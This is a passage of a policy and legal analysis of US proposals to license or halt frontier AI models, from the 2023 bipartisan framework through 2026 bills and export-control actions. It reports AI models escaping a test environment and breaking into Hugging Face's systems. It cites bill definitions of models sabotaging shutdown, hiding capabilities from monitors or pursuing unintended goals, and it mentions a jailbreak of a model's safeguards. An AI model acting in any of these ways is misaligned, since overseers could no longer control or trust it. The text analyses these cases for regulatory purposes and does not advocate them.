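The senators set out their plan in the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, a short outline for a bill without the definitions and penalties that a statute would need. The entry of the same title in AGORA (2023), a database of AI laws and policies, dates it to 7 September, five days before the third hearing.

The first of the framework's five parts is headed "Establish a Licensing Regime Administered by an Independent Oversight Body". The text from Senator Blumenthal's office applies this regime to companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and to companies that develop models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. The senators thus combined Altman's approach, which regulates models by what they can do, with Montgomery's, which regulates them by how people use them.

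These companies would have to "register with an independent oversight body". The next sentence turns to licensing requirements, which would include registering information about models and would depend on the developer maintaining four programmes:

- **Risk management**, presumably a standing process for finding and reducing dangers.
- **Testing before deployment.** The framework names no tests and sets no result that a model must achieve.
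- **Data governance**, which would most likely cover how the company collects, protects and uses training data.
- **Adverse incident reporting**, so that the authorities hear about failures after release.

The framework uses "register" and "license" for what looks like the same process. The difference matters because an agency can refuse a licence, while registration alone would give it no power to refuse anyone, as with New York's filing rule. The framework also does not explicitly forbid an unlicensed company from training or releasing anything.

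The heading and the body's power to audit "companies seeking licenses" suggest that the senators did intend to require actual permission. Blumenthal also described the plan in September as a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development. On that reading, the framework would license firms based on whether they have the right programmes, not on whether a particular model is safe.

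Under the framework, as under S. 2938, a company could apparently still release a new model after its tests showed that the model gave useful help with a biological weapon. The company's risk management programme might oblige it to hold the model back, but the framework doesn't require this or allow the oversight body to block the release. At the hearing, Smith praised the framework but described a stricter rule than the text contains, saying that a company would need a licence before making a model available. Amodei had asked for tests that a model must pass, but the framework doesn't include that requirement.

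The framework also has no deadline for a decision, no grounds for refusal and no procedure for withdrawing a licence, although Graham and Altman had agreed in May that withdrawal was essential. A drafter turning it into a bill would first have to add the missing prohibition, since without one the licence has no legal effect.

The oversight body would also cooperate with other enforcers, perhaps including state attorneys general with the same authority to enforce the law. It would report on technological developments and on economic effects such as changes in employment. Strong conflict-of-interest rules would apply to its staff, because regulators who expect to work for a company later may go easy on it now.

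The second part concerns legal responsibility. People could sue AI companies for breaching privacy, violating civil rights or causing other recognised harms, and the oversight body could also take action against the companies. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. It would also prohibit certain harms, including non-consensual sexual deepfakes of real people and election interference.

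The third part would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. The fourth, on transparency, would require developers to disclose essential information about training data, accuracy and safety, and would give users a right to know when they are dealing with AI. It also provides for a public database of models and serious incidents, for which registration would be useful even if no company needed a licence.

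The last part protects consumers and children. It requires "safety brakes" when companies use AI for important decisions, and its examples are notice to the person affected and a right to human review. But Smith used the same term for a way to shut down a system that controls the electricity grid or the water supply, so a bill would need to define it.

### The case for a licence

The fullest academic argument for this kind of regulation, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues who included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, appeared between the first and third hearings. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) identified three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them before release. It is hard to make a released model reliably refuse harmful requests. Once a model exists, its abilities can spread through theft, publication of the weights or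 imitation by others.

Together, these problems are a reason to act before release. Amodei added in July that a company running a model on its own servers can still change it or cut off a user, but loses that control once the weights are public.

Anderljung and colleagues first proposed processes for setting safety standards, then registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were doing, and finally ways to make companies comply. Licensing was one of those ways, suitable only for the most dangerous activities. Registration in their scheme is a separate step that can come years before a licence, so the framework's two words could have described two stages.

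Hawley's alternative in May was to let people sue. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more, and that existing law has gaps, for instance where a foreign actor produces billions of pieces of false information. Lawsuits also won't make a company careful enough if an accident could cost far more than the company owns, because it can't lose more than that. A licence can require precautions in advance. The two methods work together, and the framework included both.

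### Capture, open models and weak tests

Opponents of licensing worry first about capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Hawley said this had been the history of American agencies for a hundred years. Marcus also warned of rules so burdensome that only large companies could comply, but which did little to improve safety. This was an obvious concern because the head of a leading laboratory was asking for licences.

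Conflict-of-interest rules help with the first danger, as do private lawsuits, since a victim can sue even if the agency does nothing. Neither lowers the cost of compliance. Altman proposed a threshold high enough to spare start-ups, independent researchers and most open-source projects that cost, so that the rules would mainly affect OpenAI, Google and a few others. But a small company that began to catch up with the leaders would face the full cost of a licence just as it became a serious competitor, so a fair scheme would also need predictable fees, deadlines and a right of appeal.

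Blumenthal had a different worry, that Congress could create ten agencies and companies would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. Russell estimated in July that about $10 billion a month was going into start-ups pursuing AGI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation over the same period. No agency could match that spending. It may not have to if companies must produce the evidence and the agency only judges it, as with drugs, though officials would still need to recognize poor evidence.

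The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing could not stop open models from spreading for long, because the cost of building a capable model keeps falling. They also thought that licensing would concentrate the market. If thousands of products depended on a handful of approved models, one flaw would affect all of them.

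The framework would probably have been especially difficult for open developers. They could have reported the incidents they heard about, but they couldn't have observed what happened on other people's machines. An agency that enforced the incident-reporting requirement strictly might therefore have refused them licences without deciding to ban open models.

Amodei and Bengio answered that most open-source work was valuable and that only the largest models needed control. Amodei thought the risks from the open models released by mid-2023 were "relatively limited", but he worried about where they were heading. Bengio noted that very few companies could then train the largest models, which made it practical for the government to regulate them. This reply is good for a limited time. A licence could delay the spread of a dangerous ability while society prepared defences, and Bengio wanted heavy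 spending on them because "no regulation is going to be perfect". But the delay shortens as training becomes cheaper, and Anthropic's 2026 figures on training compute have strengthened Narayanan and Kapoor's objection since they wrote.

The most serious difficulty for an approval gate is whether anyone can test a model well enough to decide. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined this in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a combination of required experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They found several ways in which frontier AI fits this model poorly:

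- The product is hard to define. A pill keeps its composition, while a developer or customer can alter a model or connect it to new tools after approval.
- Nobody knows the full range of possible harms, let alone how likely each one is. A drug trial at least measures outcomes chosen in advance.
- Harm can spread to people who never used the product.
- Different parties may train, modify and deploy the same system, so it is unclear who should apply for approval and answer for the result.

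Witnesses at the hearings gave further reasons to doubt that testing was reliable. Marcus explained that if a model's training data contain the material used to test it, the result is a poor measure of how it handles anything new. Amodei said that it was not easy to find all of a system's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely, which is what creates the risk. A careful test could also later prove to have missed something. He warned that without better measurement, the whole regulatory apparatus would become a "rubber stamp".

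Supporters of licensing reply that methods improve when the law requires them. Russell pointed to nuclear power, where he said regulators once accepted designs with one major core accident every 10,000 years and had since raised the standard to one every 10 million years. But that progress depended on a scientific understanding of reactors, and Russell said the equivalent for AI was in its infancy. Carpenter and Ezell also thought approval regulation could become more workable as governments learned from other rules and testing improved.

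The other reply is that a weak test may still catch an obvious danger. An agency could refuse a model that clearly helped with a biological weapon even if it could not certify any model as safe. This seems right, but it supports a narrower power than the FDA's. The agency would block models for specific, demonstrated dangers, without requiring companies to prove safety in general. If it did require that proof and no test could provide it, the agency would approve either nothing or everything, depending on how strict it was.

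### Altman's change of position

On 8 May 2025, almost two years after his first appearance, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing on winning the AI race. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman and a critic of AI regulation, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow the European Union and create a heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

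At the same hearing, Altman said that some policy was good but that it could easily go too far. Cruz's question was loaded, and its comparison was loose, because the EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models but does not require official approval before release. Altman could consistently oppose a burdensome process for many products and favour a licence for a few extremely powerful ones.

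But he didn't draw that distinction in his answer, and the licence he had proposed in 2023 was itself a form of prior approval. He had told Kennedy that he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale, and require models to pass tests before deployment. His reason was that future systems would be more dangerous than current ones. By 2025 OpenAI's models were considerably more capable, so on his earlier reasoning the case for a licence should have become stronger.

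Competition with China probably explains part of the change. Altman had already said in 2023 that an agency might slow American companies and let China move faster, but at the time he treated this as a risk to avoid when designing the agency. By 2025 he treated it as a reason not to require approval at all. Amodei had argued that controls on the supply of advanced chips would preserve the American lead, which would give the country "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies. Dally disputed the premise, saying that no nation controlled a "chokepoint" in AI development.

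Altman's interests may also have played a part, but they don't settle whether he was right in either year. At the end of the May hearing, Blumenthal had warned about industries that tell Congress "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules", though he thought the witnesses that day were sincere. Even so, the companies had endorsed a licence before anyone had written down who could refuse it, on what grounds or by when, so their support committed them to little at that stage.

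## Bills that leave the decision to an official, a private auditor or a court

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which filled several gaps in the 2023 licensing framework. Four more designs followed in 2026. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June. In July, House members introduced two bipartisan bills on the same day, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

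The five proposals differ on who can stop a model, and OpenAI's gives no one that power. But under all five, a model can go on sale if the government does nothing, unlike a new drug, which the government must approve first.

| Proposal | Who can stop a model | What they must find | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S. 5616 | An under secretary of commerce | The developer has not done enough about weapons and cyber risks | The developer can most likely release |
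| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | Not applicable | The developer can release once a deadline passes |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | The developer can release, with a published report |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed incident has already happened | The model stays in use |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | The developer can release |

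### S. 5616: a veto for a Commerce Department official

Republicans Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King introduced the bill on 19 December 2024. It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later, but its text is still useful because it gives a named official the power to refuse a model.

The official would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, who would run an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The president would nominate the Under Secretary, who must have national security experience. The Senate would have to confirm the nominee but would not vote on individual models. The bill authorises $50 million for the office.

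The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or hacking. It applies only if the model also "is accessible to users in the United States". This is a drafting mistake, because a model waiting for its first review isn't yet accessible to anyone outside the company. A court would probably look past the literal wording, but changing it to "that the developer intends to make accessible" would avoid the argument.

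The review under S. 5616 has five steps:

1. The office designs a test within a year of enactment. It measures how far a model raises chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks above a baseline, meaning what a person could do without any covered frontier model.
2. The developer runs the test on its own model and sends the office the results, with written notice that it wants to deploy.
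3. The Under Secretary may open a review and request more material. A review must finish within 90 days of the office accepting the notice.
4. The Under Secretary scores the results against a standard rubric and may prohibit deployment if the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks of these kinds to national security.
5. The Under Secretary tells the developer within five days and explains any refusal.

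Since the baseline leaves out every covered model, a new model could exceed it while giving no more help than products already on sale. This keeps the standard from weakening each time a company points to a competitor's model, but it also means the office could reject a newcomer's product even if established companies already sell similar ones.

After a refusal, the developer can ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The first review, the second review and the appeal can each take up to 90 days, so a developer that went through all three could wait about nine months. By then its model might be two generations out of date. The bill doesn't mention the courts, although general administrative law would normally let the developer sue.

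Anyone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model faces up to ten years in prison. For other violations, the Under Secretary can impose fines of up to $1 million a day. S. 2938 later set its minimum fine at that amount.

These penalties are severe, but the ban they enforce covers only models that the Under Secretary has already prohibited. The bill does not require the developer to wait during the 90 days or specify what happens if a deadline is missed. The Secretary of Commerce could fill the gap by regulation, because the bill lets the department set timelines. Without a regulation, a developer could apparently release a model the same day it sends its notice. An Under Secretary who reached a decision on time but sent it on the sixth day would also seem to lose the power to prohibit the model.

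The developer therefore has to produce the evidence, but the official has to find a problem with it to stop deployment. This makes S. 5616 more of a veto than an approval requirement. Adding one sentence that forbids deployment until the review ends would make it an approval requirement.

The grounds for refusal are limited to weapons and hacking, and the office may not require tests for anything else. A model that deceived its operators or resisted shutdown would pass unless it also raised one of those risks. The short list makes testing more manageable and avoids the vague definitions in S. 2938. Its omission of loss of control now looks like a weakness, because that risk became a main focus of the bills that followed in 2026.

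Developers could train models without permission under S. 5616, but they would have to follow standards for security and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of large data centres would have to report the sites' locations. The reporting threshold is a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed. Officials would then know which sites could train a covered model, which would be hard to find out under S. 2938. Commerce would also have to send Congress any changes it recommends to the definition of a covered model at least every two years, but only a new law could adopt them.

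### OpenAI's blueprint: a compulsory test with no veto

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) goes through it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. The blueprint's central proposal is to require that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before their public release. This requirement would begin once CAISI had the expertise and capacity.

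CAISI would test models and make recommendations, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model. It would also publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded to them. This is a participation requirement, like the one in S. 2938. The blueprint also says that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one company. That is hard to reconcile with leaving each release to the company that built the model, unless "pace" refers only to the general rules.

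The blueprint is unusually clear about what happens if CAISI misses its legal deadline. The developer may deploy without penalty, whatever the reason for the delay, including a shortage of staff or computers. Khan objects that the rule would then be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. If the review period started when a developer submitted a model, the company could benefit from handing over material slowly. S. 5616 avoids this by starting the period when the office accepts the notice, but a slow office could then delay the start.

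Khan accepts that it is valuable not to have a single government censor between a company and its release. Disclosure before release and liability afterwards might be enough for most risks, but they are weak protection against a catastrophe, because a lawsuit can't undo one. OpenAI proposes in its blueprint that companies stay liable for severe harms, with no blanket protection for those that follow the rules, but it doesn't say what standard of care a court should apply.

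Khan's other main worry is that Congress might override state laws on the same risks, as OpenAI wants, before CAISI has working methods. The state rules would then disappear while the federal ones could not yet function. The blueprint partly answers this by saying that the override should come with the federal framework "in place", and that CAISI should take on new duties gradually. A bill could make the override depend on CAISI's readiness by delaying it until CAISI had completed, say, its first five evaluations.

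### The FRONTIER Act: licensed private verifiers and an emergency order

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), it would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety report before each new frontier model. Private auditors licensed by CAISI would have checked these developers. The draft would also have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

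The catastrophic-risk part became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. This is the bill that safety advocates later preferred to Anthropic's. It replaces the single revenue test with three levels of duty, for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations:

- **Every frontier developer** publishes a report on a new model before or at the same time as releasing it.
- **A large developer** also publishes a safety framework and hires an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. The threshold is $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years.
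- **A very large developer** must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether its safety measures are good enough. The threshold is $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

The duty on very large developers goes beyond the Illinois law, whose auditors check only whether a company has kept its own promises. A verifier must report at least every six months, and its assessment covers models the company uses internally as well as those it sells.

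Under the bill, a private firm acting as verifier decides whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is sensible but very hard to apply. A verifier who expected a model to speed up cancer research might accept a risk that another verifier would find intolerable. The Commerce Department has some control over these judgments, because it must approve a verifier's methods before licensing it and can set minimum requirements for assessments.

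The verifier can't block a release, and the verification rules don't directly forbid a company from releasing a model after a bad assessment. The verifier recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do about them, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether those plans are adequate. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

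The Secretary can then issue an emergency order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The order can suspend or restrict training, release or internal use, so it can cover more than a requirement for approval before release. The Secretary must put the finding and its factual basis in writing and must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but doesn't need that official's agreement.

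The Secretary bears the burden of proof, but it may be easier to meet than it sounds. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the harm could be years away. A determined Secretary could use that wording to stop almost any model with a serious unsolved danger. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly, so drafters should say which meaning they intend.

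The Under Secretary can raise the bill's compute threshold by regulation but cannot lower it. Yet the bill directs the Under Secretary to take account of more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold. An official acting alone could therefore release companies from the rules, but extending the rules to smaller, equally capable models would require a new Act.

Much of the argument about this approach concerns the verifiers, since each developer chooses and presumably pays its own. Fathom, which supports the bill, likes that competing verifiers can improve their methods and that the government can revoke a licence. The government must do so if models that a verifier approved turn out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a good reason to report defects. They have less to fear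 from lawsuits, because a victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to the June draft because audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets. The July bill addresses much of that concern by letting developers impose confidentiality rules on verifiers and redact the public version of a report. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen complained that without federal staff to enforce it, the law would be "just words on paper". Licensing private firms reduces the number of officials needed, but the emergency power still requires a Commerce Department that can judge a verifier's warning. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, few enough for the government to assess them itself.

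The override of state laws drew the most opposition. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Two union presidents called it a giveaway to the industry, and the conservative Republican Chip Roy called any such override a "non-starter". Even Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who favoured the auditors, wanted the states to keep leading. Companies reply that they can't follow a different rulebook in every state. That objection will matter more if the three state laws, which are now very similar, diverge.

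The bill's prospects are uncertain. Semafor reported in September 2026 that only a Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a chance of passing before 2027. That bill's text was not public at the time, but Cruz said it covers catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", a shorter list than the one in S. 5616.

### The AI Kill Switch Act: a shutdown after an incident

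Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face. The bill requires companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off users and shut it down completely, and lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. It does not provide for any review before release.

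The Secretary must first determine, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of these incidents "has occurred":

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
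- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The government has to establish that an incident occurred, but minor cases of concealment or unintended goals count even if nobody is harmed. These definitions are broad, like those in S. 2938, so the Secretary would probably have grounds to act against most leading systems at some point. The main limit is that the order must be "proportionate", so a small incident might justify suspending some accounts but not shutting down the whole service.

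A model can keep running unless the Secretary issues an order. After an order, the company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order can cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but Congress has no vote on it.

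The bill defines coverage in dollars, while other bills count computing operations. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices and the company earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous year. The computing threshold therefore changes with the price of renting chips. For example, if a chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rented for $2 an hour, $100 million would buy about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the rent halved, the same money would buy twice as many, and a system just over the old limit would no longer be covered. The Secretary can correct for this because the bill requires the department to update the definitions by rule every year. Unlike S. 2938, it doesn't require Congress to approve the change.

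Two phrases in the AI Kill Switch Act might defeat its purpose. If "such technology" means the particular system, a new model would have no revenue from the previous year, and its developer might not be covered when the model is newest and least understood. The bill should count revenue from all of a company's AI systems together. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. The government could argue that the test ended when the models reached a real company's systems, but the bill should make this explicit.

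Supporters of the House AI "kill switch" bill include the campaign group ControlAI and the AI Policy Network. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) quotes the network's president, Mark Beall, as arguing that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". The Trump administration generally holds that heavy restrictions could damage American competitiveness. The bill also complicates diplomacy. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that other governments were already wary of Washington's control over the American models they use. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had reportedly asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch".

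A power to stop a model after an incident is easier to defend than one based on predictions, because there is evidence that something went wrong. But it has little value against a harm that is catastrophic the first time it happens, or once people have downloaded the model. The bill would therefore be useful alongside a requirement for approval before release, but it would be a poor substitute for that requirement.

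### Anthropic's draft: the government has to persuade a judge

In June 2026 Anthropic took a stronger position than OpenAI. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to have legal authority "to block or deter dangerous deployments". Khan described Anthropic's framework as a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed the tests. The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026).

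The draft that leaked on 16 October makes the blocking power much harder to use. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court. The department would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause harm above the thresholds in California's SB 53.

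The government would carry the whole burden of proof. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the evaluators who had examined the model. A judge deciding whether a model could help someone make a pathogen would therefore give no special weight to the experts' conclusions. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from *not* blocking.

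Calvin and other critics thought the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and Stanciuc reports that no other agency or official could suspend one either. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft "doesn't replace" the government's other national security authorities or export controls. Both accounts can be true only if the ban on suspensions has an exception for those powers, which a revised text ought to state.

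Critics also attacked the draft's provisions for evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, as under the FRONTIER Act, but would certify themselves and need no licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". The draft gives the department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim points out that, because the draft overrides many state laws, only Congress could tighten the rules. Congress would therefore have the final decision on standards and, as in S. 2938, no deadline for making it.

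Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino's reply. Cimino said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic ultimately wanted, that its language on state laws would change, and that it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds. He also said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, though he accepted that the standard should not be so high that the government could never use the power. He compared the procedure to those for urgent workplace and chemical dangers.

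Mowshowitz objects that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He adds that the workplace safety law Cimino seems to have had in mind is faster than it sounds. It lets a judge issue a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz also worries about abuse, especially by officials who use the threat of an order to get their way. Hashim thinks this fear explains the draft, which he sees as a company's attempt to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it.

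Both sides could accept more of each other's arguments than their rhetoric suggests. An official could suspend a model immediately, on written grounds, for perhaps ten days. The suspension would then end unless a judge extended it, and the judge would have to weigh the harms of both releasing and blocking the model. The government would still have to prove its case, but the model would be offline in the meantime.

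## How the US executive controlled model releases in 2026 without a licensing law

In June 2026, the Trump administration used an export law to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models. It also asked OpenAI to keep another model from the general public, and OpenAI agreed. Congress had passed no law requiring approval for new models. Critics call the result a licensing system, although ten days before the first of these steps the president had signed an order that disclaimed creating one.

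### What the June order asked for

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask officials whether a model still in development was covered, give them access to it for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early.

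The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to those partners, so the public might wait longer. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days. The White House pulled that draft on 21 May, after the president reportedly worried that it would hold back American companies competing with Chinese ones.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The president had little choice because, as Just Security points out, a compulsory permit would have needed either an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one.

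The disclaimer limits only its own section of the order, and a later clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Developers therefore had no assurance that the government wouldn't use other legal powers to stop a model.

### How an export law stopped a domestic release

On 12 June, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the letter's text in News Times (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model to any country or transfer it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was.

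Although the letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, it led to a domestic shutdown because export law also covers transfers inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, which included some of Anthropic's own staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the company switched both models off for everyone within hours because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. A developer that already checked its users' citizenship could have continued serving Americans.

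Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Such letters take effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often sent them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The department had never used one to cut off foreigners everywhere from a product.

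Congress did give the department broad powers over exports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main law on technology with both civilian and military uses. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. But the letter covered every foreign national, including Canadians, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

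Even if these provisions apply to Fable, the department still has to show that using a model over the internet is an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or code. In 2016 the department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explained that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

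The government could reply that a model's answers leak its technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can give the rival's model much of the first model's ability without access to its weights. *Harvard Law Review* doubts that this is enough, because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

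Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the government's position at least plausible. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build hacking software might count as technology. On that theory, though, the department would have to justify blocking all the harmless answers too, by showing that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones.

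He also notes that in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote use of American technology. He takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. That is reasonable evidence, though legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency already has.

Congress had therefore authorised controls on sending sensitive technology abroad, and perhaps on remote use by foreigners, but had not authorised anyone to decide whether an AI model was safe enough for Americans. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which makes a ruling on these questions less likely.

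### The disputed reason for the letter

The letter gave no specific reason. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that a "highly credible trusted partner", reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. He said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

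Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had seen the technique find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

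The government has not published a technical finding, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth. Anthropic also said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. If so, that testing did not protect the company from a later order. This may be reasonable, because an authority needs to be able to respond to new evidence, but it also needs to explain what that evidence showed.

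### Anthropic's models return and GPT-5.6 waits

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", a phrase the letter did not explain.

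Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July. DW reports that the company had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. According to Bove (2026) in *Fortune*, Lutnick said the two weeks of talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. A regulator could use that phrase to justify almost any condition.

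Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, then asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the preview at the government's request. It also said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, RANE (2026) reports.

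The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, ending a restriction that had lasted 12 days. Fable was unavailable for about 19 days. Both delays were much shorter than the 90 days that S. 5616 would have allowed for a first review, but neither company knew in advance how long it would wait.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

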